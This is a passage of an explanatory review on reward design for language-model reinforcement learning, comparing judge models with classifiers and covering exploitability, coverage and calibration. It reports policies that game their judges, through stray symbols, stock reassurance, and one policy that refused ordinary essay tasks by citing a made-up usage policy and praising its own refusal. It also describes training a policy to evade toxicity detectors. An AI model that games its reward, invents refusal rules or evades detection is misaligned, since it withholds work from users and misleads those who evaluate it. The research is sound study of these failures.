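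Lyu and colleagues tested this on maths problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and seven judges, using Huang's 13 types of bad answer and Zhao's introductory phrases. By itself, the policy produced these only 19 times in 174,760 responses, so they first fine-tuned it on examples that included a small share of each. The policy learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 it first used the type with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone would have predicted the right type in 6 of those runs, and the policy's tendencies alone in 2.

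None of the runs with the smaller xVerify model ended in exploitation. This supports Huang and colleagues' result under harsher conditions, because the verifier was the only reward, with no rules applied before it, and the policy had already learned to produce the bad answers. Policies again exploited Huang's own fine-tuned verifier, doing so in all three runs on hard problems. They exploited the less accurate model it was fine-tuned from in only one.

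Newer judges have fewer weaknesses, but the remaining ones can still be large. Qwen3.6, a 35-billion-parameter model released in 2026, rejected almost every type of bad answer but accepted one stray symbol as an answer on 84.7 per cent of problems. Patching a known weakness may not help for long. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the type of bad answer that the policy had settled on in an earlier run, the policy began exploiting another type only 10 or 20 steps later than before.

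Exploitation happened only on hard problems. The reason lies in their training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which generates several responses to a prompt and measures each score against the group's average. In a group of eight where the judge accepts a share q of the responses, an accepted response gets an advantage of

A = √[7(1 − q) / (8q)]

On hard problems, the more vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of the responses early in training, which gives an accepted response an advantage of about 1.9. On easy problems they accepted almost two-thirds, which gives an advantage of about 0.7. A successful trick therefore gets much more reinforcement when most other responses fail than when most are correct.

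Lyu and colleagues tested one small policy for 300 steps on problems with whole-number answers, and only with known types of bad answer. A stronger policy may find others, and their method can't estimate the exposure of a weakness nobody has thought to test.

### Boilerplate in open-ended text

Exploitation can be harder to recognise in open-ended writing, which has no correct answer to compare with. When Bai and colleagues trained their Constitutional AI policies for too long, some became overly harsh towards people who asked harmful questions. Others added stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of their replies to provocative prompts. A friendly sentence that suits one reply can raise the score of nearly every reply, so repeating it is an easy way to gain reward.

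The reward came from the preference model, so the judge that had applied the principles never evaluated the over-trained model's replies. It might have scored the boilerplate lower than the preference model did, or just as highly.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a case in which a judge model rewarded boilerplate. An automatic optimiser was rewriting another model's instructions to raise the judge's scores. Its instructions eventually made the model start every explanation with a fixed preamble full of terms the judge favoured. The optimiser did not use reinforcement learning, so the problem comes from optimising against a judge rather than from any particular algorithm.

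### Judges that reason before scoring

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, ran the most thorough comparison of judges for open-ended tasks. They treated a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the "gold standard" and fine-tuned smaller judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. Some output a score directly, while others also learned to reproduce the large model's reasoning. The researchers then trained policies on the smaller judges' scores and had the gold-standard judge rate the results.

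Every policy trained on a direct-scoring judge eventually hacked it. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from the judge they had trained on, while their gold-standard scores fell. Larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, delayed the hacking but didn't prevent it. Neither did a drift penalty or rubrics that the gold-standard judge had written for each prompt.

This complicates Huang and colleagues' first explanation, because direct-scoring judges write no reasoning for a policy to steer, yet here they were easier to exploit. Ordinary accuracy would not have revealed the problem. The 14-billion-parameter direct-scoring judge scored 87.8 for agreement with the gold standard on Krippendorff's alpha (where 100 is perfect), slightly above the 85.9 of a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge.

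Policies trained on the reasoning judges earned high scores from the gold standard. But when Liu, Yu and colleagues read the most successful policy's responses, they found that it had stopped doing the task. When asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, it refused, cited a usage policy it had made up, and added a note praising its own refusal. They inspected more than 100 responses, and all of them followed this strategy.

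The strategy also worked on a judge that was not used in training. This 8-billion-parameter policy scored 89.6 per cent on the creative writing section of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, while Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2. Someone looking only at the scores would have concluded that reasoning judges had solved the problem.

The researchers had already warned the gold-standard judge about manipulative responses. They then added rules to its instructions aimed at this particular strategy, but it still failed to detect the pattern. A developer can quickly change a judge model's criteria, but the judge may not be able to apply them to text that a policy has optimised against it.

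### A single score against a written judgement

*Echo-N1* (2025) comes closest to comparing a classifier-like scorer and a judge model on the same open-ended task, empathetic conversation. One reward was WorldPM, a reward model that outputs a single number. The other was a 32-billion-parameter judge, fine-tuned to reason about what the user needed and then compare the policy's reply with a good reference reply. In 98 per cent of test pairs, WorldPM picked the reply that annotators preferred. The judge did so in 93 per cent, but its test was stricter because it had to make the same choice whichever reply came first.

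In training, the ranking reversed. The policy severely hacked WorldPM, while training on the judge remained stable. This supports the common expectation that a judge is safer, but the judge was also given the reference reply, which *Echo-N1* considers necessary. WorldPM is also not a fixed classifier like R4 Target, since it learned a general standard of quality from comparisons.

Other tests suggest that single-score models are fragile in open-ended tasks. *HARVE* (2026) gave eight public reward models pairs of answers, one sound and one altered to exploit a common weakness. The models scored the sound answer higher in 67.5 to 84.1 per cent of pairs, where guessing would give 50. When the alteration removed expressions of uncertainty, one model chose the sound answer only 21 per cent of the time. The largest model, with 20 billion parameters, did worse than several small ones on most types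 of alteration.

General judge models did no better in another part of *Echo-N1*, which tried to make a chatbot sound more human. Even with careful prompting, leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were only 42 to 51 per cent accurate at classifying text as human or machine-written. When the developers used general models like these as the reward, the score kept rising while the policy produced increasingly strange text. A judge model's broad knowledge is of little use if it can't recognise the quality being rewarded.

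### What makes a reward exploitable

The amount of training is one of the main factors in these results, along with whether the scorer is a classifier or a judge. A scorer that holds up in a short run may still fail in a longer one. In Liu, Yu and colleagues' experiment, policies trained on reasoning judges improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps before their scores rose sharply. A developer who had stopped at step 500 might have seen no sign of the made-up refusals.

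The policy matters too, and not only its general ability. Liu, Yu and colleagues trained three different models on the same reasoning judges, but only the one based on Llama 3.1 became so effective at deceiving other judges, which they attribute to differences between the starting models. Lyu and colleagues' formula gives a more specific reason, which is that training can only build on tricks the policy already sometimes produces. A policy doesn't have to be stronger than a judge to deceive it, since an 8-billion-parameter model deceived both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1.

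Giving a scorer more input can help or hurt. *Echo-N1* compared two versions of a judge trained to recognise human-sounding replies, one that saw only the reply and one that also saw the conversation. The reply-only judge was right on 91 per cent of a set of deliberately difficult examples, against 31 per cent for the other. But it failed in training because the policy learned to write natural-sounding replies that made no sense in context, a flaw the judge could not detect without the conversation. In Zhao's experiments, by contrast, judges did better without the question, which adds little when a judge only has to compare an answer with a reference.

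How much a scorer can check depends on the task. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) rates the risk of hacking as substantially higher when there is no checkable answer, because a policy can then satisfy the reward without reasoning any better. Even with reference answers, more varied questions seem to make hacking worse. When Huang and colleagues moved from maths to general science, their fine-tuned verifier's reward diverged from GPT-4o's after about 200 steps instead of 450.

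R4 Target's input and task both make it easier to exploit, since it reads only the response and has no reference to compare it with. Claude has the same weaknesses in the AWS example, where it too rates a sentence by itself, although a developer could also give it the user's question.

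## How much of the intended behaviour does each reward measure?

Coverage is the share of the intended behaviour that a reward responds to. To check whether a reward covers one quality, such as accuracy, a developer can write pairs of responses that differ only in accuracy and see whether the more accurate one reliably scores higher. If the developer also decides how much each quality matters, coverage becomes a single number:

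C = Σ vₖ · mₖ

Here vₖ is the importance of quality k, and the importances add up to 1. The term mₖ is 1 if the reward passes the test for that quality and 0 if it fails. If the developer of a medical chatbot gives accuracy an importance of 0.6, relevance 0.3 and freedom from hate 0.1, R4 Target covers at most 0.1 of that goal. The same classifier might cover nearly all of the goal of a developer who only wants to stop a model from producing hate.

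A reward can fail to cover a quality for three reasons:

- The scorer measures the wrong concept.
- The scorer's input leaves out context that the judgement depends on.
- The text is unlike anything the scorer learned to recognise.

To tell these gaps apart, we can ask what score a careful person would give if they applied the scorer's criterion to exactly the text the scorer receives. If they would give the same unwanted score, the criterion is wrong and should be changed. If they couldn't decide without seeing more, context is missing and the scorer needs a fuller input. If they would get it right and the scorer doesn't, the text is too unlike what the scorer was trained on, and the scorer needs better training.

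### The wrong concept

R4 Target is designed to detect abuse aimed at group characteristics, so a reply that politely tells someone to double the dose of a prescription drug should get a high "not hate" score. Better training on the same definition wouldn't change this, because the score would be correct under that definition.

A classifier's behaviour can also differ from its definition, so the definition is only a first estimate of what the classifier covers. In Hugging Face's example sentences, R4 Target gave a high hate score to "he is a douchebag", though its annotators' guidelines exclude insults to individuals. Perhaps some of the older datasets it was trained on counted such insults as hate.

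*HaloGuard 1.0* describes a classifier with nearly the opposite target. It detects users' requests for dangerous or illegal help, and its developers expressly exclude insults and hate speech, which they consider a categorically different task. Both models are safety classifiers, but a text that one was built to detect may be outside the other's scope.

### Missing context

Suppose one user asks what a propaganda leaflet claimed, and the policy replies, "Immigrants are criminals." Another user asks for the policy's own opinion and gets the same reply. The first reply reports a claim and the second endorses it. A classifier that receives only the reply gives both the same score, however well it was trained. To fix this, a developer would have to add the prompt to the input and retrain the classifier on labelled conversations.

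Classifiers also make this mistake when the text itself contains enough context. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested models on counterspeech, or replies that oppose hateful claims and often repeat them. One such reply repeats the claim that Jews are born greedy to trace it to medieval stereotypes. A hate-speech classifier based on RoBERTa, the type of small language model behind R4 Target, flagged 18 per cent of the counterspeech as hateful. GPT-4 flagged 9 per cent, although the margins of error overlap.

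The researchers then changed GPT-4's instructions to explain the difference between using and mentioning hateful language, give examples, and tell it to reason step by step. Its false alarm rate fell to 1.6 per cent, while the share of hateful statements it caught fell only from 80 to 78 per cent.

False alarms like these could teach a policy to avoid quoting hateful claims even to rebut them. The size of the problem depends on how often such quotations come up. *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024) found that removing quoted text and replacing slurs in counterspeech barely changed its average toxicity scores. A chatbot that answers questions about history would probably face the problem more often.

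Cutting text short also removes context. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) found in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* that 20 tokens could be too few to judge toxicity, and that cutting a word in the middle could leave a fragment that looked like a swear word.

### Implicit toxicity

Even a classifier that measures the right concept and has enough context can miss toxicity expressed in an unfamiliar way. *Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2023) prompted GPT-3.5 to write toxic replies without toxic words, through sarcasm and euphemism, among other devices. One reply defended child labour in the Industrial Revolution by saying that the children learned valuable skills. Four classifiers gave this reply toxicity scores between 0 and 8.5 per cent.

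These classifiers missed between 64 and 97 per cent of the replies that human annotators considered toxic. An older OpenAI language model, prompted to act as a judge, missed 58 per cent. It had missed only 9 and 11 per cent on two existing collections of implicit hate, so a judge model can also fail on a new style of text.

Wen and colleagues mainly wanted to train a policy to evade detection, but one of their comparison runs directly tests a classifier as the reward. They started with a policy that had learned to imitate GPT-3.5's implicitly toxic replies, then trained it using only a classifier's toxicity score, with the usual drift penalty. Multiplying their toxicity rates by the average miss rate of the five detectors gives these results:

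| Share of all replies | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic and detected | 12.6% | 2.9% |
| Toxic and missed | 41.4% | 18.0% |
| Not toxic | 46.0% | 79.1% |

The policy did become less toxic. Even the toxicity the detectors missed fell by more than half, which suggests the reward had some effect beyond the cases they could detect. But detected toxicity fell by over three-quarters, so relying on the detectors alone would have overstated the improvement. An ordinary model would also start with far less implicit toxicity than this one.

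The researchers trained a new classifier on an older dataset and 4,000 human-labelled examples they had collected from GPT-3.5 and their most evasive policy. The new classifier caught 79 per cent of that policy's toxic replies, while the one used in the reward caught 10 per cent.

These classifiers are now old, but the problem remains. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that even GPT-4o frequently misreads hate expressed through metaphor. *HatePrototypes* (2025) tested BLOOMz-Guard, a 3-billion-parameter safety classifier, on a collection of implicit hate. It scored 49 out of 100 with its standard method and 61 when classifying text by similarity to representative examples.

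Recent safety classifiers still do best on text like their training data. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) trained three versions of one classifier, each on a different dataset of user prompts. The researchers measured F1 for unsafe prompts, which combines the share of unsafe prompts caught with the share of flagged prompts that are unsafe. Each version did best on a different test set, presumably the one matching its training data. Scores were 84 to 89 on that set and 69 to 83 on the other two.

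### Penalties for dialects and identities

A reward can also depend on things unrelated to the intended behaviour. Toxicity classifiers have often scored harmless text as toxic because it mentions a minority group or uses a minority dialect.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2 and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting a text. One method, which uses a toxicity classifier to steer the model as it writes, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in the English associated with white Americans, but by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned identities such as "gay" or "Muslim".

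They trace the bias to the training labels. Annotators unfamiliar with African-American English often wrongly labelled it toxic. Much real abuse targets minorities, so a classifier can also learn to treat mentions of a minority group as a sign of abuse.

Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind compared scores from Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, with human ratings. They trained one model only on documents with very low toxicity scores. Of this model's outputs that Perspective still scored as toxic, 30 per cent contained the word "gay". The model produced at least one apparently toxic continuation for 22 per cent of prompts that were tweets in African-American English, against 14 per cent for tweets in white-aligned English. Human raters found no clear difference between the two sets of continuations.

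Neither study used a classifier as a reinforcement learning reward, but a biased reward could have a similar effect by penalising harmless mentions of a group. Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022) tried to prevent this in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models* by training a classifier to predict both whether a comment was toxic and which gender, religion, race or sexual orientation it mentioned. Presumably, learning to recognise identities separately makes a classifier less likely to treat mentions of them as toxic.

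When they used its toxicity score to train GPT-2 with PPO, the share of toxic prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation out of 20 fell from 70 to 4 per cent. Scores also improved on prompts about every identity group they tested. But those scores came from Perspective, which has the kind of bias they wanted to remove. A policy that changed the subject whenever a prompt mentioned Muslims could do just as well on this test.

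### Extending a judge's coverage with a new principle

A new principle can extend a judge model's coverage without new labels because the model has already learned about medicine, manners and many other subjects from general text. The instructions determine which parts of that knowledge affect the score. For example, changing the prompt improved GPT-4's treatment of counterspeech.

Suppose a parent asks whether honey is safe for an eight-month-old with a cough. It isn't, because honey can cause botulism, a dangerous illness, in babies under one. The policy might answer, "What a caring question! Yes, a little honey is a gentle remedy." It might also answer, "No. Honey can give babies botulism." The scores below are invented, with the judges rating from 1 to 10:

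| Scorer | Polite, wrong answer | Blunt, correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity classifier ("not hate" logit) | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Judge with a harmlessness principle | 3 | 8 |
| Same judge with an accuracy principle | 1 | 10 |
| Judge that lacks the fact, with an accuracy principle | 9 | 5 |

The classifier measures the wrong concept, so it slightly favours the friendlier answer. The harmlessness principle works here because the mistake is dangerous and the judge can detect the danger. The principle would help much less if the policy had only given the wrong year for when a vaccine was invented. An accuracy principle covers both mistakes, but the last judge still rewards the wrong answer because it can't detect the error.

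A reference answer can supply the missing knowledge. In *MedUPS* (2026), which trained models on uncommon medical cases, a judge model compared each answer with a reference. It rated from 0 to 2 whether the answer was correct, specific, grounded in the case and complete, and these ratings set the reward:

R = (3·s_correct + s_specific + 2·s_grounded + s_complete) / 14

If the honey answer got 0 for correctness and completeness but 2 for specificity and grounding, its reward would be 6/14, or 0.43. A perfect answer would get 1, so the reward ranks the two correctly. But if every answer in a group is wrong, the policy can still earn more reward by making its mistakes more specific and better grounded. The developers chose the weights in advance and did not test others.

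### A judge that couldn't check the answers

*HRLAIF* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) gives a clear example of a judge that couldn't apply its criterion. The Tencent researchers had GPT-3.5 compare responses to 18,500 prompts, trained a reward model on its choices, and used the reward model to train a 13-billion-parameter policy.

This basic form of RLAIF made the policy less harmful. On a standard toxicity test, toxic responses fell from 1.84 to 0.76 per cent. Human evaluators also preferred the trained policy's responses to the original's, with a win rate of 58 per cent. But the share of responses they found satisfactory fell from 62.9 to 58.3 per cent, and the average score on four tests of knowledge, maths and coding fell from 47.3 to 39.4.

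According to Li and colleagues, the policy won comparisons mainly by improving the style and detail of answers that were already satisfactory, but the extra detail introduced errors elsewhere. Although GPT-3.5's instructions emphasised helpfulness, it tended to favour detailed, well-presented answers even when they were wrong. On multiple-choice questions, it did no better than guessing.

To repair this, they changed the labelling of maths and multiple-choice questions:

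1. GPT-3.5 checks each response's final answer with the help of a standard answer.
2. Every correct response ranks above every wrong one. Two wrong responses count as a tie and have no effect on the reward model's training.
3. GPT-3.5 compares the reasoning of the correct responses only.

| Type of prompt | Choices that matched people's, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 48% | 82% |
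| Maths | 56% | 80% |
| Open questions | 78% | 78% |
| Other tasks | 57% | 57% |

They also added 1,000 pairs in which a harmless rewrite ranked above a harmful response. With both changes, satisfaction rose to 65.0 per cent, the average test score stayed at 47.3, and toxicity fell slightly further. Labelling cost 0.35 yuan per prompt instead of 0.32, compared with an estimated 150 yuan for human labels.

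The human evaluation used only 240 prompts, so the gain in satisfaction amounts to five responses and could be due to chance. The earlier decline is more convincing because it continued later in training and the test scores fell too. The repaired version's test scores also fell with longer training.

The fix requires reference answers, which many tasks lack. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites evidence that judges without a reference answer tend to give wrong answers too much credit. But judges that rely on a reference answer alone tend to mark down correct answers that it omits.

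### Results across subjects and languages

Benchmarks mostly compare judge models with general reward models that output a single number, as a classifier does. Their results provide little evidence about narrow classifiers such as R4 Target.

*LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent comparison, and it covers law, mainly Chinese law. It tested how often each scorer chose the better response in 1,331 pairs. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.7, was right 86.9 per cent of the time. The best classifier-style model, which Skywork built on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, reached 78.1 per cent.

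Much of that gap may come from the size and knowledge of the underlying model. The ordinary 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, prompted as a judge, scored 75.7 per cent, slightly less than Skywork's version. The way the researchers built the benchmark may also favour judges. For tasks that rules couldn't score, a language model rated the responses against a rubric, and the researchers kept only pairs on which a human annotator agreed with the automatic ranking.

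Giving judges reference answers helped more reliably than asking them to write their own criteria. Reference answers raised Claude's accuracy to 91.8 per cent and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3's from 77.8 to 86.1 per cent. When the judges first wrote a rubric for each question, most results barely changed, but Kimi K2.5's accuracy fell from 80.7 to 71.8 per cent. Huang, Zhou and colleagues suggest that such rubrics list generic qualities like clarity and miss the legal issue.

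Classifiers do better on other benchmarks. They had the best overall results in *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), which tests the scoring of long responses, but on mathematical reasoning most reached only about 70 per cent and generative models did better. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) similarly describes single-score reward models as efficient and often strong on familiar data.

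A judge can also detect a difference between responses that its ratings don't show. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), judges that rated responses from 1 to 10 often gave the same rating to several responses to the same prompt. A reward based on these ratings doesn't train the policy to prefer the best of the tied responses. Lee and colleagues' method avoids many of these ties by averaging the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each.

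Results in English may not carry over to other languages. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) tested four judges and four reward models on professionally translated versions of the same responses in 23 languages and found a bias towards languages with less training data. If a policy can choose its language, a bias like this could reward it for switching to one of those languages.

Few researchers check for such problems. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) found that only 33 of 650 papers mentioning judge models focused on multilingual work or languages with few resources, and that those 33 tended to rely too heavily on the judges. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) recommends validating both the judge and the prompting method for each language.

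### When a narrow classifier is enough

A narrow classifier makes sense when the target is also narrow and the text resembles the classifier's training data. HaloGuard's smallest version has only 0.8 billion parameters but averaged an F1 of 90.9 on seven tests of harmful requests, the best result among the open models compared. It missed 9.5 per cent of harmful inputs and wrongly flagged 4.3 per cent of harmless ones. A much larger judge with a broad set of principles would cost more to run and might do no better on that task.

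The same reasoning applies to a developer who is satisfied with a policy except that it sometimes produces hate speech. A hate-speech classifier can target that fault while a separate reward for helpfulness, or at least the drift penalty, protects the rest of the policy's behaviour. The developer can also cap the classifier's reward at a chosen "not hate" probability, so that the policy gains nothing by raising the probability further.

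## Are the scores calibrated, and does it matter for training?

A scorer is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Suppose a classifier gives each of 100 responses a 90 per cent probability of being harmless. It is calibrated on those responses if about 90 of them are harmless, and overconfident if only 80 are.

The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the probabilities into bins, typically ten, and compare the average probability in each bin with the actual frequency:

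ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |freq_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of responses in bin b, N is the total, freq_b is the share that were harmless and conf_b is the average probability. If 80 of those 100 responses were harmless, the bin is off by 10 points. If the classifier also gave 60 per cent to another 100 responses, and 60 of them were harmless, that bin is off by 0. The ECE is then 5 points.

A scorer can have a low ECE and still be a poor reward. In this example, 140 of the 200 responses are harmless, so a scorer that output 70 per cent every time would have an ECE of zero. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that such a scorer doesn't distinguish right from wrong. A policy would learn nothing from it, because every response would get the same reward. Many researchers therefore also report the Brier score, the average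 squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower is better, and here the classifier gets 0.205 and the constant scorer 0.21.

### Logits, probabilities and log scores

Training depends on the size of the differences in reward as well as on the ranking. With a hate-speech classifier, the developer sets that size by choosing an output. The table shows how much reward a policy gains when the gap between the "not hate" and "hate" logits rises by 4:

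| Change in the logit gap | Reward is the gap itself | P(not hate) | log P(not hate) | −log P(hate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 to −2 | +4 | +0.12 | +3.88 | +0.12 |
| −2 to 2 | +4 | +0.76 | +2.00 | +2.00 |
| 2 to 6 | +4 | +0.12 | +0.12 | +3.88 |

In the last row, the probability rises only from 0.88 to 0.998. The log of P(not hate) mostly rewards the policy for moving away from obvious hate, while the negative log of P(hate) mostly rewards it for making harmless text score as even more harmless.

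In its detoxification example, Hugging Face tried the "neutral" probability, the log of the toxicity score and the raw "neutral" logit as rewards. Training converged much more smoothly with the raw logit. Hugging Face doesn't explain why. Judging from the table, the reason may be that ordinary models seldom write anything toxic, so most responses start where the probability curve is nearly flat, and a probability reward hardly distinguishes them. The logit doesn't necessarily produce better text, since readers would probably see no improvement when a plainly harmless sentence goes from a gap of 2 to a gap of 6.

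The raw logit can also change when the classifier's probability does not. Softmax depends only on the gap between logits, so logits of 2 and −2 give the same probability as logits of 5 and 1. Hugging Face's code rewards the "neutral" logit alone, which is 2 in the first case and 5 in the second. A policy could therefore earn more reward without becoming any less hateful by the classifier's estimate. The log odds, which Ziegler and colleagues used for sentiment, avoid this problem.

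Some training algorithms remove part of the effect of scale. GRPO, for example, usually divides each response's advantage by the standard deviation of its group's rewards. For three responses with logit gaps of −2, 2 and 6, this gives the following advantages:

| Reward | Gap of −2 | Gap of 2 | Gap of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit gap | −1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| P(not hate) | −1.15 | 0.45 | 0.70 |

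Training neither encourages nor discourages the middle response when the reward is the logit gap, but encourages it about two-thirds as strongly as the best response when the reward is the probability. Doubling all three gaps would change the second row but not the first.

Calibration matters most when a developer uses the probability itself as the reward or adds it to another score. If the probabilities are calibrated, the average reward equals the share of responses that are harmless, and an extra 0.1 always means a response is 10 percentage points more likely to be harmless. Without calibration, a weight that balances safety against helpfulness well at one level of risk may be badly wrong at another.

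### Soft, hard and clamped labels

In Constitutional AI, the scale of the reward depends on the labels used to train the preference model. Bai and colleagues checked the judge's probabilities against test questions about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and found them reasonably well calibrated. They got much better results using these probabilities directly as soft labels than using hard labels, which record only 0 or 1, and they suspect that good calibration was the reason.

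Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a label of t for the better response implies a score gap of log(t / (1 − t)). With a drift penalty of weight β, full training then multiplies the odds between the two responses by exp(gap/β):

| Label for the preferred response | Implied score gap | Change in odds with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | × 2.25 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | × 9 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | × 16 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | × 9,801 |
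| 1 (hard label) | No limit | No limit |

Real preference models don't fit every label exactly, so actual gaps are smaller. Still, the table shows why the difference between a judge's output of 0.80 and 0.99 matters, even though the same response wins in both cases.

When the judge reasoned in writing first, its soft labels were close to 0 or 100 per cent, because it had usually named the better response in its reasoning. Limiting the labels to between 20 and 80 per cent helped slightly, and the 40 to 60 per cent range that Bai and colleagues adopted helped more. Without a limit, the policies learned to give more extreme responses. Bai and colleagues describe these comparisons qualitatively, without numbers.

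The tighter limit probably didn't make the labels calibrated. If the reasoning judge was right 85 per cent of the time, a calibrated label would be 0.85, with a score gap of 1.73, but the limit cuts the label to 0.60 and the gap to 0.41. The labels would then be far too cautious, yet they produced better policies. Smaller gaps may have helped by making training less aggressive. They may also have given more influence to helpfulness, which the same preference model learned from human comparisons. Training on labels of 0.85 would help distinguish these effects from any benefit of calibration.

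Later work confirms that written reasoning makes a judge's probabilities more extreme. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had judges rate responses from 1 to 9, with and without writing a short explanation first. On RewardBench, with ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's rating distribution was 0.103 without the explanation and 0.039 with it.

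The narrower distribution can discard useful information. When Wang and colleagues averaged the possible ratings, weighted by probability, as Lee and colleagues do in direct RLAIF, Llama 3.1 8B picked the better response 79.3 per cent of the time without an explanation and 72.7 per cent with one. But reasoning helped some small judges a great deal when they chose between two responses directly. Without it, the accuracy of one such judge, Prometheus 2, fell from 75.4 to 33.4 per cent on another benchmark.

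### How overconfident are judge models?

Researchers commonly get a judge's confidence by asking the judge to state it, asking the same question repeatedly and counting the answers, or reading the token probabilities. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a model can be well calibrated on one measure and badly calibrated on another.

Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared all three on JudgeBench, a set of 350 difficult pairs in which one response is correct and the other subtly wrong. They tested 14 models and took ten answers per pair for the repeated-sampling measure. Five of the models show the range among the stronger judges:

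| Judge | Accuracy when stating confidence | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, ten samples | ECE, token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 77% | 12 | 7 | 7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 77% | 12 | 13 | Not listed |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 18 | 35 | Not listed |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 26 | 35 | 34 |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 39 | 47 | 45 |

GPT-4.1 was wrong on 37 per cent of pairs, and its calibration error under repeated sampling was almost as large, at 35 points. The two figures are close because a judge that gives the same answer nearly every time looks nearly certain even when it is wrong. Repeated sampling measures how consistent a judge is, which is a poor substitute for how likely it is to be right.

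The results for the weakest models are harder to interpret. Mistral Nemo chose correctly only 20 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50, and Tian and colleagues don't explain why. JudgeBench is also difficult by design, so these judges may be better calibrated on ordinary pairs.

Other tests favour stated confidence over token probabilities. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge compared 490 pairs of responses. When its token probabilities gave responses an average 98 per cent chance of winning, those responses won only 61 per cent of the time. When the judge stated its confidence instead, responses it gave an average 88 per cent chance won 76 per cent of the time. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that its method of asking judges to state their confidence improved calibration on three benchmarks. Leading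 models released after 2025 kept their accuracy with this method, while older models lost some.

These results seem to conflict with Bai and colleagues' finding that token probabilities were reasonably calibrated. This may be because their judge had only been pretrained, whereas the later judges had been trained further as assistants. The test questions also differed, so the comparison can't show whether the extra training explains the conflict.

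Better calibration doesn't necessarily make stated confidence a better reward. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) had six general language models decide whether content was unsafe. Stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities for every model, but token probabilities were better at ranking correct decisions above mistakes. GRPO compares responses within a group, so it may benefit more from better ranking than from better calibration.

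### Reward models and safety classifiers

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that only the difference between two Bradley–Terry scores has meaning, so a developer who wants the probability that a single response is correct has to fit a separate conversion. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) applied the sigmoid function to a Skywork reward model's raw scores without fitting a conversion, and got an average probability of 0.90 for responses that were correct only 47 per cent of the time.

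*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) tested the gaps between reward models' scores by converting the scores for four responses to the same prompt into probabilities that each response was the best. Better-calibrated models were usually more accurate too. The link was weakest for mathematics and precise instructions, perhaps because a small slip there can make a whole response wrong. Thies and colleagues leave open whether better calibration improves the policy.

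Training can improve calibration a good deal. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trained reward models to output probabilities for different levels of quality. Their ECE on RewardBench was 10.6 points, or 5.2 with an additional training method, compared with 26.7 for the baseline, Qwen2.5 32B.

For safety, Hu compared the six general models with four dedicated safety classifiers, or guards, on the same items. The guards had an average ECE of 13 points on benchmarks without known overlap with their training data, against 20.5 for the general models. They also raised fewer false alarms, though two missed 34.5 and 50.2 per cent of harmful items. This comparison favours specialised training, but it doesn't test small classifiers like R4 Target, since the guards are language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

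An average can also hide the errors that matter most when the scores are used as a reward. Llama 3.1 8B had an ECE of 3 points on harmful items and 73 on harmless ones, because it flagged 85 per cent of the harmless content, usually with high confidence. A policy trained on its probabilities would lose reward for a lot of acceptable text.

Much of the general models' overconfidence was easy to correct. Hu used temperature scaling, which divides a model's log odds by one number fitted to labelled examples. Dividing by 3 turns log odds of 6 into 2, which lowers the probability from 99.8 to 88 per cent. This method cut the six models' calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, to roughly the guards' average or below. The scaling doesn't change any decision or the order of the scores. If the reward is the log odds, dividing by 3 has the same effect as tripling β. If the reward is the probability,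 scaling also changes the relative size of the differences in reward between responses.

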